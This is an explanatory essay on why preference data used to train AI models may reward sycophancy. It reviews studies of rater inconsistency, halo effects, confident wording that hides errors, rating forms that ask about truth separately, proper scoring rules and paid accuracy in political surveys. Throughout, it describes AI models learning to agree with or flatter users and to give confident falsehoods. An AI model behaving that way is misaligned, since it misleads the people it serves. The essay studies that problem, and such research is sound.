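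To do better, the reward model has to identify which ten users are wrong. That takes knowledge of medicine, history or whatever the prompt is about, while agreement is often visible in the first sentence of the response. A large reward model may well be able to identify common misconceptions but still reward agreement with obscure ones.

Asking raters about truth separately would not remove this shortcut. Perfect truth ratings would also favor the agreeing answer in 90 pairs out of 100, so a model trained to predict them could learn that agreeing answers are true. Changing the mix of pairs would help, because if users were wrong in half of them, agreement alone would not predict which answer is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how validity, content and the user's openness to criticism are distributed in a dataset and reweighting it before training. They examined these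 labels but did not train a model on them. Their training experiment used AI-written grading rubrics instead.

Preference data may also contribute less to a finished assistant's sycophancy than these arguments suggest. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after the later preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

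The preference data leaned toward sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user's stated opinion from disagreeing, and chosen answers matched it more closely than rejected ones for all three models. But the example conversations matched it about as well on average, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. Larger AI models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of those conversations, so human ratings may have had an earlier, indirect influence that the study couldn't trace.

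### Labels with no settled preference behind them

All of this assumes that each choice reflects something the rater valued. Ghafouri and colleagues tested that assumption by looking for people who had rated the same thing twice. Widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats, so the researchers instead used PRISM, in which people score answers to a range of prompts, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100.

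In PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20 percent). One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, when two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 29 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

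Random inconsistency among raters would shrink a measured preference for agreement rather than create one. If a fifth of raters flipped a coin and the rest chose agreement 60 percent of the time, 58 percent of the labels would favor agreement. Raters with settled preferences could therefore favor agreement somewhat more than the gaps above imply.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be more harmful, by an average of 13.2 points. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters alike gives unstable, more permissive judgments too much influence.

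Part of this relationship may be an artifact of the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings and consistency will tend to occur together even if those raters think no more carefully than others. The 18.6 percent shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't establish whether filtering would improve a reward model.

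These were judgments of harm, and nobody has shown a similar bias in judgments of agreement. A rater with no real view might pick the friendlier answer, the longer one, or the one on the left. Showing raters a small share of pairs twice, with the order reversed, would test whether position affects their choices and require few extra ratings.

### Liking agreement, or knowing the user is right

Users are often right, and when they are, raters who care only about truth will prefer answers that agree with them. This could explain much of the average gap, and it fits the findings that gaps are large for valid claims and that answers that wrongly challenge the user regularly lose. It doesn't explain why answers that wrongly agree won more than half the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, or the +23.4 gap for invalid moral claims. In those cases, some raters must have been mistaken, been persuaded,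 or liked agreement.

Personal advice offers a closer look at fondness, because people asking for it often want support as well as information. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets and measured how far the answers protected the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in conversation. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as hedged suggestions instead of instructions. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it.

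Raters therefore seem to have rewarded a gentle manner more than agreement in substance, so they may have liked answers without believing them. But the comparison has limits. In separate tests, AI models accepted the user's framing in 90 percent of their answers, while people did so in 60 percent. If the answers in preference pairs follow a similar pattern, few pairs give raters a chance to choose an answer that questions the framing.

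The later version of this work, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), again concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it found higher rates of sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, but the differences were small. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which matched the majority view of three human experts at least 83 percent of the time.

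The gap also varies with how users present their claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labeled users as having low openness if they seemed defensive or wanted validation, and high openness if they invited criticism. When the claims were valid, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 21.8 points for low-openness users and 13.4 for high-openness users. In HH-RLHF, it was 19.3 and 13.9. Users in both groups were right, so truth alone doesn't easily explain the difference. When Chatbot Arena users were wrong but open to criticism, the gap was −3.5, which means voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

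Someone who sounds defensive may simply be more certain, so this may not show that people who want agreement reward it. A Chatbot Arena user with a credence of 0.95 in a false claim will sincerely vote for the answer that agrees with it, while one with a credence of 0.55 who asks for criticism may be glad to learn that the claim is false. None of these datasets records what the rater believed. An AI grader's verdict can't replace that information, because it is about whether the claim is true, not whether the rater believed it.

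The dataset contains a clue to raters' beliefs only when they write their own prompts, and the wording of those prompts is only a rough clue.

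## Trials of rating forms that ask about truth and liking separately

Preference datasets could record what raters believe if rating forms asked them, and researchers have tried four ways of asking. One rater can score each answer on several scales, such as correctness and helpfulness. One group of people can judge errors while another judges overall quality. A rater can pick an answer first and then say whether a statement in it is true. Or a rater can mark each error where it occurs in an answer. All four methods rely on people judging whether an answer is true without being influenced by how much they like it.

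### How liking spreads to other judgments

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike argued that people are bad at rating separate qualities independently. Raters seemed to decide that a person was good or poor in general and then rate every quality accordingly, which psychologists call the halo effect. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.64 with ratings of character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be that closely related in reality.

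Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that people with pleasant personalities may actually be better looking on average, so correlations alone can't show that one judgment influenced another. They therefore changed how likable a person was and kept everything else the same. They showed each of 118 students one of two interviews with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with an accent. In one he was warm and respectful toward his students. In the other he was cold and explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

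Students who saw the warm interview liked him much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold interview found them irritating. Opinions of his accent split about evenly after the warm interview but were overwhelmingly negative after the cold one. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so he hadn't simply smiled more in the warm one.

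Most students denied that liking the man in the interview had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold interview even reversed cause and effect, reporting that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. Asking raters whether liking influenced their truth ratings would therefore be a poor check.

But whether an accent is appealing is itself a question about liking. A rater who knows that antibiotics do nothing for colds can rely on that fact, and so may be less swayed by the halo effect than a student judging someone's mannerisms.

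### Correctness and helpfulness on the same form

In Nvidia's large public HelpSteer datasets, the same rater scores an answer on several scales. For the first dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had about 200 contractors score answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Across 37,120 answers, correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.85. The four narrower scales together explained 73.0 percent of the variation in helpfulness. Squaring the correlation shows that correctness alone explained 72.7 percent, so the other three scales added almost nothing.

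The correlation was even higher, at 0.94, in the second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three people rated each of its 21,362 answers. Wang and colleagues think correctness mattered more because newer models had made nearly all the answers coherent, so an answer's helpfulness depended largely on its factual accuracy.

That is quite plausible, since an accurate answer is usually more helpful. Someone with a cold gains more from learning that the tablets won't work than from instructions for taking them with food. A halo effect, in which raters give answers they like high marks on everything, would produce the same correlation. The definitions also overlap. The HelpSteer2 form combined correctness with completeness, so an answer with no false statements could still lose marks for leaving something out. One worked example in the guidelines is a list of eczema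 treatments that breaks off mid-word and gets 3 for both helpfulness and correctness.

A rough calculation suggests that raters' mistakes on the two scales were related. After cleaning, agreement between raters was about 0.79 for both correctness and helpfulness, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Each final score is the average of three raters' scores. If correctness and helpfulness were the same quality, and raters' mistakes on one scale were unrelated to their mistakes on the other, the averaged scores would have a correlation of about 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79), or 0.92. The actual correlation is slightly higher. A halo effect would explain this, but so would oversight, because a rater who misses a wrong dose will rate the answer as both correct and helpful.

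Ratings of different qualities aren't always this closely correlated. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) examined human ratings from six kinds of text generation task and found that most pairs of criteria had correlations below 0.5. The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. For image captions, the correlation between correctness and thoroughness was only 0.41. Noisier raters may explain some of the difference, since noise also lowers correlations.

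A correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness scores still leaves room for false answers that raters like, which are the answers that matter most here. Suppose a dataset has HelpSteer2's average scores and spread, and one answer in a hundred is appealing but false, scoring 0 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. If the two scores matched exactly on every other answer, the correlation would still be about 0.95. The useful test of a correctness scale is how raters use it on mixed pairs, and a correlation over the whole dataset is very little evidence of that.

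HelpSteer2's form did include a checkbox for false premises, which comes close to identifying such pairs, but the guidelines define it in two ways. Raters are to tick it when the answer fails to address a false premise, according to the overview, but when the user's instruction is based on one, according to the detailed instructions. A good correction of the belief about antibiotics would get a tick under the second definition but not the first. Raters could also mark that they were unsure of their correctness score when they couldn't verify something important, which is a small step toward recording credence.

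The same project later tested whether the extra scales improve a reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters filled in the scales for two answers and then chose between them. Their choices closely followed the difference in helpfulness scores (correlation 0.90). A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a general test of picking the better answer, and one trained on all five scales scored 92.4. The correctness scale therefore added no measurable benefit for general quality. RewardBench doesn't measure a preference for flattery, so this comparison doesn't show whether the scale would help reduce it.

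### One group for errors and another for quality

Having different people rate truth and liking prevents a rater's liking score from directly influencing that rater's truth score on the same form. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to check answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. Another group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 answers included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models, and the rest were existing reference texts.

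The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies (answers that misrepresented material in the user's request) lowered it much less, though someone reading a news summary would presumably care a good deal about both.

The quality raters may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't mind them much or because they didn't notice them. Refusals are obvious, while factual errors take work to find, and agreement within the error group was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors. The quality raters were not asked about truth, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the low weight reflects their preferences or their beliefs.

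An attention check in the study was also a good test of the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and contradictions, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then expected to find other faults. Some raters may instead have ignored the instructions and taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong answer to this question".

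The error group also gave an overall score after checking for errors, and these scores followed the errors more closely than the other group's did. Looking for mistakes first evidently changed what people thought of an answer. This makes the score a worse measure of what users would like without prompting, but it may be what designers want if raters otherwise forget to consider the facts.

### Confident wording hides errors

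In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding answers that refused the request.

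| Requested tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most there. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the rise in their own rate from 20.3 to 24.6 percent could easily be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2 percent and the researchers' 24.6 percent for assertive answers is much too large to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

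Although these crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately on the form, the confident tone still misled them. This could be a halo effect, since people also gave assertive answers higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality). It could also be ordinary persuasion, although a language model told to sound authoritative will do so whether or not its facts are right.

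Either way, moving the truth question to a separate group doesn't solve the problem, because the people who missed the errors were looking for them. A better remedy may be to remove the tone before anyone judges the facts. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a precedent, a competition for systems that turn structured data into sentences. The organizers collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately, and hid the source data from people judging naturalness so that accuracy wouldn't influence them. Chat evaluations could do the reverse by showing the truth group only a plain list of an answer's claims, such as "antibiotics shorten colds", without the sympathy or the air of authority.

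### A truth check after the choice

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) is the most direct test of adding a truth question to a preference form. It reports four experiments with a total of 300 American crowdworkers. Each worker saw five pairs of ChatGPT responses and chose one from each pair.

Two experiments used responses that mixed true and false statements. One version looked like an ordinary response, and the other had true facts in bold, underlined text and false ones crossed out in gray. The other two experiments used questions about events after ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. One response included a disclaimer that the model might not have the answer, while the other confidently gave a false one. The instructions described both responses, so people could tell which was which.

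For each kind of pair, one group of participants chose the response they preferred. Another group chose and then had to say whether a sentence from their chosen response was true.

| Preferred response | No truth check | Truth check after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text over text with its errors marked | 60.1% | 51% |
| Confident falsehood over admitted ignorance | 69.6% | 68.25% |

The truth check seems to have made people more willing to accept the markings, but the penalty for wrong answers may also explain their choices. Anyone who answered the truth question wrongly had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. Only the marked text displayed the correct answer, so after the first pair or two, people may have chosen it to avoid the wait, a possibility Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues raise. However, people who chose the marked version answered correctly only 74 percent of the time,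 barely better than the 70 percent for the unmarked version, so many of them can't have been using the markings.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues tested whether each percentage differed from 50, but didn't test the two against each other. The percentages come from separate groups of 74 and 75 people, and each person made five choices. The nine-point drop would have a margin of error of about seven points if all those choices were independent, and about 16 if each person made the same choice every time. The actual margin is somewhere between, so the drop may be real, but the data don't establish it.

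The marked and unmarked texts contained the same errors, and participants commented that the unmarked one looked neater, so preferring it isn't the same as preferring falsehood. Marking the errors in a less ugly way might have done more than the truth check did.

The choice between a confident falsehood and admitted ignorance is closer to the case of Colin, who likes an answer he doesn't believe. The truth check made almost no difference here. When people chose the falsehood, they then answered the truth question correctly 85 percent of the time, so most of these choices can't be explained by people not knowing the answer was false. A form that recorded both answers would have shown when a rater knew a response was false and preferred it anyway, which a single preference doesn't show.

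It is unclear how much weight this result deserves. The participants who often chose falsehoods despite the truth check also gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to a statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare them to people who believe in healthy food but buy junk food. Some participants may also have misunderstood what they were choosing, or clicked through quickly to collect their 50-cent payment. No user in these experiments had a false belief to protect, so the results concern a preference for confident answers rather than for flattery.

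The design has two further weaknesses as a way of collecting training data. It asks about the truth of only the chosen response, so the designers never learn whether the rater believed the other one. It also asks after the rater has committed to a choice, and Wu's choice blindness experiment gives designers a reason to avoid that order. Asking about the truth of both responses before the choice would avoid both problems, but it might influence the choice.

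### Judging one rule or one error at a time

DeepMind built its chatbot Sparrow (2022) using two kinds of human judgment. In one task, raters chose the response they preferred, with quotations from web searches shown beside factual claims. In another, they judged whether the chatbot had broken a particular rule, such as a ban on pretending to have a body. DeepMind trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgments, then used both to train the chatbot. This shows that a company can collect and use both kinds of label together. But most of the rules concerned harm and false claims about the chatbot itself, not the truth of its answers.

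*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), by Zeqiu Wu and colleagues, comes closer to asking raters about truth. For long answers to factual questions, raters marked stretches of text that were irrelevant, incorrect or unverifiable, and also marked missing information. They had reference passages to check the answers against. Irrelevance, factual errors and missing information each had a separate reward model, and training with all three produced fewer factual errors than training on overall preferences.

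The reference passages may have mattered as much as the form, since they can correct a misconception that the rater shares. Unlike ordinary RLHF, the training also separated the kinds of error and rewarded parts of an answer instead of the whole. The improvement therefore can't be credited to separation alone. The tests also didn't measure whether the model flattered people.

For the mixed pair about antibiotics, marking errors would work well on the agreeing answer. A rater could mark "this will clear up your cold faster" as false and leave "take them with food" unmarked, whereas a single correctness score would have to combine the two. Marking errors works less well when an answer misleads by omission, because there is no false sentence to mark. Raters can use the category for missing information only if they know what the answer should have included.

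### The form itself changes the labels

Raters with fixed opinions would report roughly the same ones on any sensible form. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. The annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers in each pair. The preference implied by an annotator's scores matched their direct choice 60 percent of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option.

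For comparison, two different people agreed 54 percent of the time when both gave scores and 59 percent when both made choices. Changing the form therefore changed a label about as often as changing the person did. Some of this must be ordinary inconsistency, but the experiment can't show how much because nobody used the same form twice. Still, the pairs that caused large disagreements under each form overlapped by only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scores and choices may measure different things.

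Smaller changes to a form also affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that splitting the task over two screens significantly changed how people labeled hate speech and offensive language, as did the order of the items. It cites survey research which found that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual ones. A question about truth should therefore be less sensitive to such changes than a question about liking, at least for raters who know the answer.

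Designers can also try to change how raters think. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways of getting people's choices to fit the formula that a learning algorithm assumes: showing people the information the formula uses, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. The experiments used tasks that involve a series of decisions, not chat answers. Rewording helped, but its effect was significant only for certain formulas in certain settings. Wording alone may therefore not be enough to separate truth from liking on a rating form, and designers would be wise to train raters as well.

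AI raters have these problems too. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared scores for two qualities of news summaries, consistency with the source and coherence. The correlation between the two scores was 0.315 for human raters and 0.979 for GPT-4 when it produced the scores together. An AI model writes its scores one after another, so the earlier ones can influence the later ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that asking about each quality in a fresh request halved the halo in AI scores for student essays, after allowing for real differences in the essays' quality.

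Asking an AI rater how confident it is can also change its labels, according to *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026). The paper recommends repeating the same form to see whether the labels are stable, and separately changing the form to see whether they stay the same. Both checks would be worth doing with people, especially before a company concludes that its new truth question measures belief.

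### What each form costs and what it can detect

None of these forms asks raters for a credence before they read the answer, so the forms can identify only some of the five ways a false answer can win.

| Design | Main added cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, several scales | More questions for every answer | A rater who likes an answer they know is false, if the halo is small |
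| Separate groups for truth and quality | A second set of raters | A false answer that is popular, but not whether its fans believe it |
| Truth check after the choice | One question per pair, plus any penalty | A rater who knowingly picks a false answer, but not why |
| Marking each error, with sources | Time to check every claim | False claims that raters would otherwise believe, but not why they would believe them |

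A rater may choose an answer they believe is false because they enjoy it or because they think the user would. A truth check can't distinguish these motives, because in both cases the rater says the answer is false and chooses it anyway. A form with several scales could distinguish them by asking separately which answer the rater prefers and which one they think the user would prefer.

Self-agreement, persuasion and motivated reasoning all lead the rater to give the same sincere answer, "true". Giving raters reference passages can correct all three kinds of error without identifying the cause, which is enough for a company that only wants accurate labels. Finding the cause would require asking raters how likely they thought the claim was beforehand, which these forms don't do, and probably also rewarding honest reports.

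Good truth labels are expensive. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence for overall scores on a pair of answers and 60 pence for checking the pair for errors, so collecting both cost three times as much as scores alone. HelpSteer2 needed about 1,000 annotators and discarded roughly half of all the annotations to reach acceptable agreement.

Companies could save money by checking only the pairs where truth and agreement might conflict. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, an AI grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues flagged about 15 percent of pairs as having exactly one answer that wrongly agreed with the user. At Hosking's prices, checking just those would bring the average cost to about 39 pence a pair instead of 90. But the people checking for errors would never see a pair if the AI grader shared the misconception in it.

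## Asking for probabilities and paying for accuracy

A rater who marks a claim "true" may be certain or guessing. Suppose ten raters judge the claim that antibiotics clear up a cold faster. Six have never thought about it, prefer to agree, and have a credence of 0.55. The other four know that antibiotics don't act on viruses and have a credence of 0.05. The claim wins by six votes to four if the form offers only "true" and "false", but loses with an average of 0.35 if the form asks for credences.

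A rater who gives a credence near one half and a high liking score likes the statement but is unsure whether it is true, while a rater who gives a credence of 0.90, as Ruth did, believes it. The unsure rater would probably accept a correction from a reference passage, while Ruth might argue with it. Designers can also train on the credence itself, as a soft label between 0 and 1, so that a hesitant rater counts less than a confident one.

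Political surveys suggest that hesitant endorsement is common. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) studied Americans who said that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. About half of them were confident, and the rest found the claim plausible but weren't fully convinced. The Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics at George Washington University points out that people can endorse a false claim in a multiple-choice survey without ever having heard of it.

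Raters may still write down a careless number. Designers can check for this by including claims they already know to be true or false. About 70 percent of the claims that a rater puts at 0.7 should be true. Designers can also pay raters for accuracy, but whether this works depends on the payment formula.

### A formula that rewards the honest number

An obvious scheme, paying a dollar multiplied by the probability that the rater gave to the correct answer, would reward exaggeration. A rater who has a credence of 0.3 in a statement and reports r can expect 0.3r + 0.7(1 − r) dollars, or 0.7 − 0.4r. An honest report of 0.3 therefore earns 58 cents on average, while a report of 0 earns 70. The payments in Wen and colleagues' programming task had a similar flaw.

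Under a proper scoring rule, a person expects to earn most by reporting their true credence. The best-known one is quadratic. Let x be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The rater loses

loss = (r − x)²

A rater with credence c expects to lose (1 − r)² with probability c and r² with probability 1 − c. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

expected loss = c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = c(1 − c) + (r − c)²

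The rater can't change the first term, which depends only on their credence. The second is zero when the report is honest and positive otherwise. With a credence of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.3 and 0.37 for reporting 0.7, so the misreport adds 0.16 to the expected loss. If the bonus is a dollar minus the loss, the rater earns 79 cents on average by reporting honestly and 63 cents by reporting 0.7.

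Small exaggerations are very cheap, however. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.3 costs one cent. Colin, who has a credence of 0.05 but likes the agreeing answer, would lose only four cents on average by reporting 0.25. Suppose that nudging the report upward gives him satisfaction worth 4 cents for every 0.1, or v = 40 cents for the whole scale, and that the stake is S. He gains vr and expects to lose an extra S(r − c)², so his best report is

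r = c + v/(2S)

He reports 0.25 at a stake of one dollar and 0.10 at four dollars. Raising the stake reduces the effect of liking on his answer to the truth question but never eliminates it.

The formula also assumes that raters care only about their average earnings. An honest report of 0.3 pays 51 cents if the claim is true and 91 if it is false, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 cents either way. A cautious rater might report 0.5 to get the certain 75 cents. Designers can avoid this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, because a rater who wants the prize then has a reason to maximize the average chance of winning.

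A more serious limitation is that somebody has to know x. A company could mix claims with settled answers in with the others and pay raters only for the settled ones. If one claim in ten counts, the expected cost of reporting 0.7 instead of 0.3 falls from 16 cents a claim to 1.6 cents unless the company raises the stake. Raters must also be unable to tell which claims count. Famous misconceptions therefore make poor test items, because a rater could recognize them, answer them carefully, and rate everything else by how pleasant it sounds.

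None of this makes an honest rater correct. Ruth reports 0.90 for the claim about antibiotics, expects to lose 0.09 and loses 0.81. Repeated losses like that might make her less confident, but she wouldn't learn any medicine from the payments.

### What payment does to political answers

Most of the evidence on whether payment changes stated beliefs comes from surveys about politics. Supporters of a president's party tend to report a healthier economy than its opponents do, even when the question has a factual answer. Some of this difference may be expressive responding, which means giving an answer to show loyalty. The definition that Malka and Adelman draw from this research in *Expressive Survey Responding* requires the answer to be insincere as well as partisan, so it excludes sincere beliefs that suit a person's party.

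In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested this with two nationally representative US surveys, of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. In each survey, participants answered five questions on topics such as unemployment and the federal debt, with a time limit to discourage them from looking up answers. Some earned one or two dollars for each correct answer. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the participant's party, minus the percentage wrong in the opposite direction.

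*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two similar experiments that instead measured the gap between the average Democratic and Republican answers, as a percentage of the answer scale. In the first, correct answers earned entries in a drawing for a $200 gift certificate. In the second, the researchers varied the size of the payment and also paid some people for answering "don't know".

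| Experiment | Without payment | With payment for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic facts, 2004: bias in errors | 12.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Economic facts, 2008: bias in errors | 9.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Political facts, gift certificate: gap between parties | 11.8% of scale | 5.3% of scale |
| Political facts, varied payments: gap between parties | 14.5% of scale | 5.8% of scale |

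Paying for accuracy roughly halved the partisan differences, though the estimates are imprecise. In the two surveys by Prior and colleagues combined, payment reduced the differences by 5.4 points with a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to around ten points.

Less partisan answers weren't necessarily more accurate. In the 2008 survey, another group received no payment but read an appeal stressing the importance of accuracy. Their bias fell to 3.4 points, about as low as with payment, but the share of correct answers barely changed (33.2 percent without the appeal and 33.5 percent with it). People had replaced some errors that flattered their party with errors that didn't. Payment did raise the share of correct answers across the two surveys, from 32.3 to 36.5 percent, but Malka and Adelman note that it didn't improve accuracy in Bullock and colleagues'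 experiments. Bullock and colleagues also tried an appeal for accuracy, which didn't narrow the partisan gap.

When the 2008 survey mentioned President Bush by name, payment and the appeal had about half as much effect, and the remaining effect was indistinguishable from chance. The drop could also have been due to chance. Still, a company that pays raters for accuracy would do well to show them only the claim, without the user's politics.

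The option to say "don't know" reduced the partisan gap in Bullock and colleagues' second experiment to 2.8 percent of the scale. People who could earn money by answering "don't know" did so nearly half the time, and the researchers placed those answers at the neutral midpoint. Malka and Adelman object that the comparison group had no such option. An unsure Democrat in that group might have sincerely guessed that unemployment rose under a Republican, in which case payment would have replaced a sincere guess with "don't know". If respondents had been asked for a probability instead, an answer of 0.55 would have recorded both the guess and the doubt.

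### Payment and the news

Researchers have also paid people to judge headlines, in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. In the first, 462 people saw 16 political headlines, half of them true, and some could earn up to a dollar for judging them correctly. Payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. People accepted headlines that suited their side more readily than headlines that didn't, and payment reduced this gap by 31 percent.

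Nearly all the improvement came from true headlines that suited the other side. People accepted 38 percent of these without payment and 52 percent with it. Across the four experiments, payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, whichever side they favored. For chat ratings, these results suggest that payment could help raters accept unwelcome corrections, but they give little sign that it would make raters reject falsehoods they like.

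The second experiment more closely resembles a form that asks about liking as well as truth. Some participants could earn money first for predicting which headlines their own party would like, and then for judging accuracy. They accepted 2.4 more true headlines than false ones, compared with 3.0 for people paid only for accuracy and 2.0 for people paid for neither. The difference between 2.4 and 2.0 wasn't statistically significant. A bonus for accuracy may therefore not be enough to refocus raters on the facts after they have had to guess what a user would enjoy.

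Across 44 US studies, payment and other treatments designed to reduce expressive responding shrank the average gap between the parties' answers from about 19 to 14 percent of the answer scale, leaving about three-quarters of the gap in place.

The effect seems to be smaller for bitterly disputed or unfamiliar claims. Malka and Adelman describe work by Peterson and Iyengar on disputed questions, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Most of the gaps were between 30 and 50 points, and payment reduced them by about a third. For questions about COVID-19, neither 25 cents nor a dollar per answer reduced the gaps. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) gave 1,344 people 20 politically sensitive statements that only experts could check from memory. Between 66 and 78 percent of the partisan difference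 remained, even though the payments were higher than in earlier studies. Letting people skip statements without penalty when they were unsure didn't reduce the bias.

This is roughly what we should expect if payment helps people use what they know. Prior and colleagues found that payment and the appeal reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but made no difference among those who knew little. A rater judging an obscure claim about drug interactions is like the people who knew little, and a reference book would help them more than a larger bonus.

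### Sincere beliefs or good guesses about the researcher

A basic objection to all of these experiments is that researchers who pay for correct answers also decide what counts as correct. Someone who thinks the official unemployment figures are rigged can still guess which figure the researchers want, and will give it if the payment is large enough. The gap between the parties' answers then shrinks even though nobody has revealed a belief.

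Betting on the future avoids this problem, because events settle the bet. In late November 2020, Graham and Yair asked 932 Republicans who would be president on January 21, and 26.6 percent said Donald Trump. The same people then chose a ticket for a $100 drawing that would pay out only if their pick was right, and 20.9 percent chose Trump. About four-fifths of those who predicted Trump would stay in office therefore seem to have meant it. In July 2021, when supporters were predicting that Trump would return to office by the end of August, the researchers compared separate groups of Republicans. Of those with nothing at stake, 14.9 percent predicted his return, as did 14.5 percent of those choosing a ticket for a $500 drawing.

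These bets tested predictions, and a person could believe the election was stolen without expecting anyone to reverse it. The stakes were also small. A $500 prize spread over 4,885 participants is worth about ten cents each, which gave people little financial reason to abandon an answer they had chosen out of loyalty. But other methods produced similar results. In one, people reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell who had endorsed the claim about fraud. By that method, 52.7 percent of Republicans believed the claim, compared with 55.0 percent who said so when asked directly. *Telling the truth about believing the lies* (Berinsky, 2017) had earlier tested several ways of encouraging honesty about political rumors, including the rumor that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and they didn't reduce the number of people who endorsed them.

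*When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) found the opposite for inflation forecasts. The study surveyed about 1,000 Americans before the 2024 election and about 1,000 after the new president took office, with roughly half taking part both times. Among people paid a flat fee, the average Democratic forecast for the coming year rose from 1.7 to 11.6 percent, while the average Republican forecast fell from 6.0 to −2.1 percent, which would mean falling prices. Others were offered up to $10, payable a year later, depending on how close their forecast came to actual inflation. This incentive cut the difference between the parties' forecasts by about 70 percent.

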